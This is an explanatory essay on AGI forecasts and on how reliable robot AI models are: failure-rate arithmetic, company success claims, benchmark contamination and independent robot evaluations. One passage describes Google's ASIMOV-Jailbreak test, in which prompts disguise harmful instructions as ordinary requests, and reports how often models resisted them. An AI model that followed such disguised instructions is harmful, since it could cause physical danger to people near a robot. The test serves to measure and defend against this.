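People can also think that current systems lack an essential ingredient and still expect AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it happens after 2065. The median date for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance implied by their median date gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

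The panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. It also forecast the longest software tasks, measured by the time an expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

In this survey, a system counts as AGI if, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, it outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A panellist could therefore expect AGI by 2040 and still expect people to be doing physical jobs, such as fitting kitchens and bathing patients, long afterwards.

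## How reliable a robot must be to be useful

The forecasters in that survey predicted which software tasks AI would complete with 80 per cent success. A robot that loaded a dishwasher with the same success rate would drop or misplace one plate in five, and few households would keep it.

Robot companies mostly treat such failures as a matter of degree. The failure rate has fallen since last year, and they expect more data to lower it further. A sceptic can answer that a machine that folds 50 shirts and ruins the next one never understood what it was doing, so more of the same training may leave its worst failures in place. The evidence on this question includes how often robots fail and also whether they fail at random or repeatedly in the same situations.

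### Twenty steps in a row

Most jobs consist of many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ.

If clearing a table takes 20 steps, a robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps clears the whole table about 82 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent per step, that falls to about 44 per cent. To clear the table 99 times out of 100, the robot would have to succeed at 99.95 per cent of steps, or fail about once in 2,000.

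That calculation assumes that a single error ruins the job, but a robot that drops a fork can pick it up again. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × r.

With p = 0.96 and r = 0.75, this gives 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.99.

| Success per step | 20 steps, no repairs | 20 steps, three quarters of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 60% |
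| 96% | 44% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.5% |

A robot has to notice an error before it can repair it. If it notices 80 per cent of its errors, it must fix 94 per cent of those to repair three quarters of the total. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 now looks for failures in live video instead of still images. Hansen and Xu say this lets it catch them while the robot is still moving. Some robots can choose between several repairs. When a washer slips in its gripper, Generalist's GEN-1 may put the washer down and grasp it again, brace it against the slot it belongs in, or use its other hand.

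The formula for P also assumes that errors occur at random. Suppose instead that a robot works in 100 homes, succeeds at every step in 96 of them and fails at every step in the other four because of the lighting. Its average is still 96 per cent per step, but it clears the table in 96 homes out of 100 instead of 44. Trying again doesn't help in the four bad homes, though it usually fixes random errors.

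### GEN-1's 99 per cent

After its hour of robot recordings for each task, GEN-1 averaged 99 per cent success. Generalist published separate figures for three tasks:

| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The columns average 19, 64 and 99 per cent, matching the averages in the company's announcement, so the 99 per cent probably describes only these three tasks. The steep rise between the two models supports the view that reliability is a matter of degree, at least when a robot repeats a task with similar objects.

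Generalist did not publish the number of trials behind these rates. It did release videos of long runs without human intervention, including runs of 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 packs of blocks. Even if the robot folded all 86 shirts correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.4 per cent, because a robot with that failure rate would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run. For 1,800 successes in a row, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.17 per cent. Both limits assume the company did not pick its best run out of several. They also assume no failures, but a robot can fail at an item and carry on without anyone intervening.

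Whether a 99 per cent success rate is enough depends on the job. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, so working without a break it would fold about 300 an hour and spoil about three, which a warehouse could throw away. A robot that sorted patients' tablets at the same speed and success rate would make about three medication errors an hour. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks need more than 99 per cent (The Robot Report, *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*, 2026).

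### Robots with people on call

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partner companies that had used its π0.6 model in work for paying customers. Weave Robotics used it to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra used it to pack online orders in a warehouse. At both companies, remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck.

Ultra's robot worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts the laundry robot's autonomy at 92 per cent, a figure it attributes to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. It also reports that the warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour.

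Weave defines these percentages as the share of total time its robot works autonomously, not as a success rate, and Ultra presumably does too. At 92 per cent, a person is helping the robot for almost five minutes of every hour. Sacra's *Weave Robotics* puts each correction to the company's home robot at roughly five to ten seconds. If corrections in the laundromat took as long, the robot there would need between 30 and 60 of them an hour.

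A robot that sometimes needs human help may still be good business. If no two robots needed help at once, one person could look after 12 robots at 92 per cent autonomy, or 27 at 96.4 per cent. Weave already sells its home robot on this basis for about 8,000 dollars (Jungco, 2026, *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*). Buyers have to accept that a stranger may sometimes see into their home through the robot's cameras. The arrangement works for laundry because a badly folded shirt can stay on the table until somebody corrects it.

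More data helped here too. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the model's pretraining, the robot needed half as many interventions per load, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42 per cent. But even if reliability is only a matter of degree, the improvement still needed can be large. A robot that fails at 4 per cent of steps would have to halve its failure rate more than six times to reach one failure in 2,000.

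Both partners sell robots and wrote their own accounts. Weave does not give the number of loads in its comparison. Ultra does not report how long the shift lasted, how many orders the robot packed or how often staff stepped in.

Even less is public about Apollo 2's 96 per cent success rate with metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the robot used Google's pairing of a reasoning model with a VLA. According to 易玉琴, Google has not disclosed the number or length of the trials, how often people took over, or how the robot's pace compared with workers'.

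Estimating a robot's success rate precisely takes many trials. If Apollo 2 succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 per cent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent.

It is also unclear whether one success means one bracket or one full container. Suppose a container holds 20 brackets. If 96 per cent is the rate per bracket, the robot fills fewer than half of its containers without a mistake. If it is the rate per container, the robot handles about 99.8 per cent of brackets correctly. In the first case the robot would need constant supervision, while in the second it might need only a check at the end of the line.

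### Broken plates and people nearby

A robot's mistakes, unlike most of a chatbot's, can do physical damage, and the cost of that damage determines how reliable the robot has to be. If each success saves an amount b and each failure costs an amount c, the robot is worth using only when

p > c / (b + c).

Suppose each success saves 20 pence of somebody's work. If each failure costs 30 pence of a worker's time to pick up a bracket, the robot pays for itself when it succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. If each failure breaks a 5-pound plate, it must succeed more than 96 per cent of the time. If each failure scalds someone and costs 10,000 pounds, the figure rises to more than 99.998 per cent. A robot that pours tea may therefore need to be far more reliable than one that sorts brackets, even if pouring is the easier movement.

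A chatbot that is unsure can usually stop safely and ask a question, but a robot cannot always stop safely in the middle of a task. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has to put the pan down somewhere first, and one helping a person out of the bath cannot let go.

Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a mechanism that adjusts a robot's movements as it works to avoid physical dangers. According to 智东西, Google's tests found that this raised the rate at which the robot completed tasks safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and by 43 per cent near people.

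The second figure limits how safe the robot can have been without the mechanism. If 43 per cent is a relative increase, the original rate of safe completion was at most 70 per cent, because a higher rate would have risen above 100. If it means 43 percentage points, the original rate was at most 57 per cent. Either way, the robot without the mechanism failed to finish safely near people at least three times in ten. Some of those failures may have been harmless, such as a task left undone, and the increase alone does not show how many failures remain.

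A simpler precaution is to stop whenever someone comes close. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 does this and resumes only when the area is empty. That suits a factory with marked walkways, but in a small family kitchen the robot might be stopped for most of the evening.

Google also tests whether people can talk a model into doing something dangerous. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak test consists of several hundred prompts that disguise harmful instructions as ordinary requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of these prompts, against 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The test covers a model's judgement about instructions, so a robot whose model passes could still knock over a child while carrying out a harmless instruction.

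### Random slips and blind spots

Robot companies have published too little about their failures to show whether those failures are scattered or concentrated. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), studies this question in 18 general models, some of which can also control robots. It uses 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

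The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that four answers to the same question, drawn from the six, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, it is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83 per cent on the usual measure but only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this one. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers in a group are correct.

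The five most consistent models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. If their errors had been random, they would have scored about 61 per cent (0.97¹⁶). They did better because they often failed the same questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

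The repeated failures seem to come from blind spots for particular details more than from a general lack of understanding. A model that did not know how to count objects should fail at all four versions of a counting question. But in most of the groups where one of the 12 best models failed, it failed at only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail at the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version.

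Many of those blind spots would matter to a robot. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects, which are common in drawers and dishwashers, often caused errors.

More reasoning barely improved Gemini 4 Carbon's performance on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. A robot that misreads a scene may therefore need to move its camera rather than reason for longer.

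The exam understates how reliable models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual human testers answered the original versions of the questions correctly 91 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' scores on single answers. Each tester answered a question only once, so nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure. But people were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were weakest, and a robot that takes over a person's manual work depends on vision constantly.

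Newer models have fewer of these blind spots. On the visual questions, the strict score rose from 74 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 90 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A failure that no retry can fix may therefore disappear in the next version, which supports the companies' view that reliability is a matter of degree. But this does little for a customer whose present robot always misses the same half-hidden handle. Before buying a robot, a customer would learn more from a list of its failures than from its average success rate.

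## How to tell a new task from a remembered one

A list of a robot's failures helps a customer decide whether to buy it, but predicting what else the robot could do also requires knowing why it succeeds. A robot that opens an unfamiliar appliance may have combined its skills in a new way, or it may be repeating a movement from one of its training recordings. People who expect broad training to produce general-purpose robots point to successes on tasks that nobody prepared a robot for. Sceptics suspect that the training data contained something very similar. The two sides often misunderstand each other because a task can be new in several ways, some much harder than others.

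### Five ways a task can be new

Suppose a robot with two small arms has trained on recordings of pouring milk from a carton into a mug in 20 kitchens. It has learned from separate recordings to open fridges and put pans on a hob.

| What is new | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| The object | Pour from a glass jug it has never handled |
| The place | Pour in another kitchen, with a darker worktop and a window behind the mug |
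| The body | Pour with a much longer industrial arm |
| The combination | Take the carton out of the fridge, fill a pan and put the pan on the hob |
| The skill | Whisk the milk until it froths, although no recording shows anything like whisking |

Real robots have handled new objects, places and robot bodies. Generalist AI found that after ten gradient steps on five minutes of data from people opening a jar, GEN-1.5 could twist the lids off unfamiliar cups and bottles. Figure's robots tidied homes they had never been in, and π0.7 folded shirts with arms for which it had no laundry recordings. With coaching, π0.7 also combined familiar steps to load an air fryer. The best candidate for a new skill is GEN-1.5's use of a dustpan to lift a block after training only with a brush.

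Combining skills matters most for a general-purpose robot, because no company can record every combination. A robot with 100 skills could combine three different ones in 970,200 sequences (100 × 99 × 98), and four in more than 94 million. Most of these sequences would be pointless, but a robot that could carry out any sensible one on request would be doing more than replaying whole jobs, even if it had practised each step.

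A new combination of known skills is hard to distinguish from a new skill. Whisking consists of holding a handle and moving the wrist in quick circles, and a robot that has stirred soup has done most of that. Any movement counts as a combination if the pieces can be as small as joint rotations. A practical test is to coach the robot through whisking milk using only instructions it already follows. If any series of these instructions gets the milk to froth, the robot lacked only the plan, and otherwise it lacks the skill.

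### Searching the training data

The closest recordings Ai and colleagues could find to π0.7's air fryer task were the two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some recordings of a single Franka arm in DROID, a public dataset. These looked quite different from what π0.7 did with the sweet potato. The developers think web data probably contributed too.

A search for the exact words "close the air fryer" would have found neither of the two episodes. One label describes pushing "the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other describes putting the basket on the left side of the counter. The search would also have missed every recording of a robot pushing in a drawer, which is nearly the same movement.

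Generalist AI compared its sweeping task with 1,891,392 scenes from GEN-1.5's pretraining, using what it calls a "nearest neighbor language search", and found little resemblance in the closest ones. A common way to run such a search is to have a model turn each description into a vector and then calculate

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a and b are the vectors for two descriptions. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but imagine that they had only two, one for cleaning and one for cooking. "Lift a block with a dustpan" might be (0.9, 0.1), "sweep the floor with a broom" (0.8, 0.2) and "turn a pancake with a spatula" (0.1, 0.9). The dustpan then has a similarity of 0.99 to the broom and 0.22 to the pancake. But sliding a flat tool under a pancake, lifting it and tipping it off is much closer to what the robot did with the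 dustpan.

A description may also leave out a brief movement in the middle of a scene. Generalist notes that many physical actions are hard to describe precisely in words, which is a good reason not to rely on words to search for them. Comparing the paths of the grippers would catch some of what a language search misses.

A stronger check is to remove the related recordings, retrain the model and see whether it can still do the task. Suppose a model loads an air fryer in 80 per cent of attempts. If it still succeeds in 75 per cent after retraining without any air fryer recordings, it hardly depended on them. If it drops to 20 per cent, while another model that lost the same number of unrelated recordings stays near 80, it depended on them heavily. Physical Intelligence ran a similar test, removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's data, but that is too large a share to show which recordings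 mattered for which task.

Developers also have to decide how much data to remove. If they remove only the air fryer examples, the robot can still learn a similar motion from drawers, but a person who had never pulled out a drawer might struggle with an air fryer too. The most informative experiment would remove data in stages, first air fryers, then other appliances, then everything with a handle. A robot that generalizes should get worse gradually, while one that relies on near-copies of the task should fail as soon as they are removed.

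No company is likely to repeat eight months of pretraining to check one task. It would be cheaper to choose the test tasks before training and leave out all related data, as Google's researchers did with types of language task in 2021.

### Contaminated tests and faulty ones

Landgrebe and Smith think that high test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence for three reasons. One is contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. They cite a study in which researchers hid incorrect answer options from commercial models and the models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

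Faulty tests are another reason. A third is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". For example, if a company trains 20 versions of a robot policy that all succeed 60 per cent of the time, tests each one 25 times and publishes only the best result, that result will typically be about 78 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith report that some AI companies similarly tested many versions in private on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, and published only the best.

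Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a software fault and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

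That percentage applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because its model o3 often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole test. The flaws mostly made models look worse than they were. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the description never mentioned. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

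Contamination raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that programmers had added it in a later version of the software. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems.

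SWE-bench Pro, a harder test meant to resist contamination, also had problems. Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored only about 23 per cent when it came out, though they grant that the harder tasks explain part of the drop. But according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score rose to 80.3 per cent within eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

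The new score was also suspiciously high. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 public tasks, but reviewers had found faults in at least 200 of them, so at least 56 of its passes must have come from faulty tasks. Some tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied the answer from a project's stored history.

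Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that a single coding score can be misleading, but it can understate an ability as well as overstate it. They also concede that a model may still have an ability that a test overstates, and that models still make measurable, though smaller, gains on tests that resist contamination. In their view, the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence against it.

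### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination can't explain Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, because nobody had found the answer before. Goodhart's law is also of little concern here, because a model that learns to satisfy a proof checker has to produce valid proofs, provided the formal statement matches the original question.

A solved problem is weak evidence of generality unless researchers also report how many others the model tried and failed to solve. They could choose a list of open problems in advance and publish the result of every attempt. A proof can also combine known techniques in a new way without demonstrating a new kind of skill.

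Developers could test a robot on a new task by having an engineer invent a kitchen gadget after the model's training has ended, so that the training data could not contain a recording of anyone using it. The robot might still have used something similar, so the engineer could build several gadgets that differ more and more from anything on sale.

### Tests by outsiders

A company that tests its own robot usually chooses the tasks, the objects and the videos it publishes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes. Each evaluator ran two unnamed policies, one after the other, from the same starting position and recorded which did better. The ranking of seven policies, based on 612 comparisons, was more accurate than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. Several of RoboArena's organizers,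 including Karl Pertsch, also helped to build π0.7, so it is not fully independent of the companies, but hiding the policies' names limits favouritism.

In 2025, Atreya and colleagues thought robot policies were still too weak for Goodhart's law to be much of a problem. But in June 2026, Pertsch's *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* reported evidence of manipulation. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. A team that recognized its own policy could distort the ranking this way. If the policy won half its comparisons and the team dropped half of its losses, its win rate would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. RoboArena has since changed its procedures and now marks policies with few comparisons.

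The best policy in a ranking may still fail most of the time, so success rates matter too. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large test on real robots, run by the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In February 2026, DM0 led one of the test's sets of tasks with a success rate of 37.3 per cent, while π0.5 had 17.67 per cent, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*.

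The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests long household jobs in simulation, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 2025 winner completed 12.4 per cent of attempts on test versions the teams had not been given, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks instead of 50 and a stricter time limit. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system came ninth with 27.3 per cent. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives 45.4 per cent for another system, but its developers recorded that figure themselves on the public version of the test.

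These scores reflect progress on tasks the robots had practised. Each task came with 200 demonstrations, and the test changes details such as where objects start. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy does not read instructions. It has a separate learned vector for each of the 100 tasks, so it could not be asked to do a 101st without further training. On 14 tasks where the policy was weak, the team used GPT-6 Astra instead, which did much better, but only after practising on training versions of the same tasks.

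The largest recent test on real robots is closer to ordinary life. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, describe 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, factories and food courts, in September and October 2026. Five VLAs and three general models, among them Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted whatever tasks the evaluators thought of, without any preparation for them. Because some systems got harder tasks than others, the ranking uses the formula

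P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a system's ability and β is a task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the system should succeed half the time. If β is higher by 3, it should succeed about 5 per cent of the time. When both systems fail a task, the estimate of its difficulty rises, so neither is blamed as much for failing it.

No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening and closing things. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7 per cent on the tasks evaluators rated easiest and 0.4 per cent on the hardest. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265.

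Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, which people had recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test. π0.5 then succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts with a Franka arm and 93.6 per cent with a pair of smaller arms. No VLA completed any task with a humanoid, even after fine-tuning. Good performance without fine-tuning did not reliably predict good performance after it. Without fine-tuning, MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in every category of task, but after fine-tuning it succeeded in only 54.4 per cent of attempts with the Franka arm.

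| Test | Preparation for the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.7 on new short tasks | None | Typically 60–80% |
| Generalist's tests of GEN-1.5 | One demonstration | 59% |
| RoboColosseum, evaluators' own tasks | None | At most 13% in any category |
| RoboColosseum, π0.5 on set tasks with two kinds of arm | 100 demonstrations | 84% and 93.6% |
| BEHAVIOR 2026, ninth-placed system | 200 demonstrations | 27.3% |

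The large gap between the companies' figures and RoboColosseum's does not show that the companies exaggerated. RoboColosseum did not include π0.7 or GEN-1.5, which are both newer than π0.5, and its evaluators could set much harder tasks than pressing down the plunger of a French press. But companies know their robots' strengths and can choose tasks to suit them. Outside developers can now use Physical Intelligence's newest models, so independent evaluators may soon try them on tasks the company did not choose.

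A low score would not show that novelty was the problem. The VLAs in RoboColosseum had trained on large datasets from the same kinds of robot, and some of the evaluators' tasks may have resembled those recordings. A robot that spills the milk in a stranger's kitchen might also have spilled it in a familiar one. Evaluators could test whether novelty matters by starting with a familiar carton, mug and kitchen, then changing one thing at a time, first replacing the carton with a jug, then changing the room, then the arm. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena's free choice of tasks makes such controlled experiments difficult, so they would have to be run separately.
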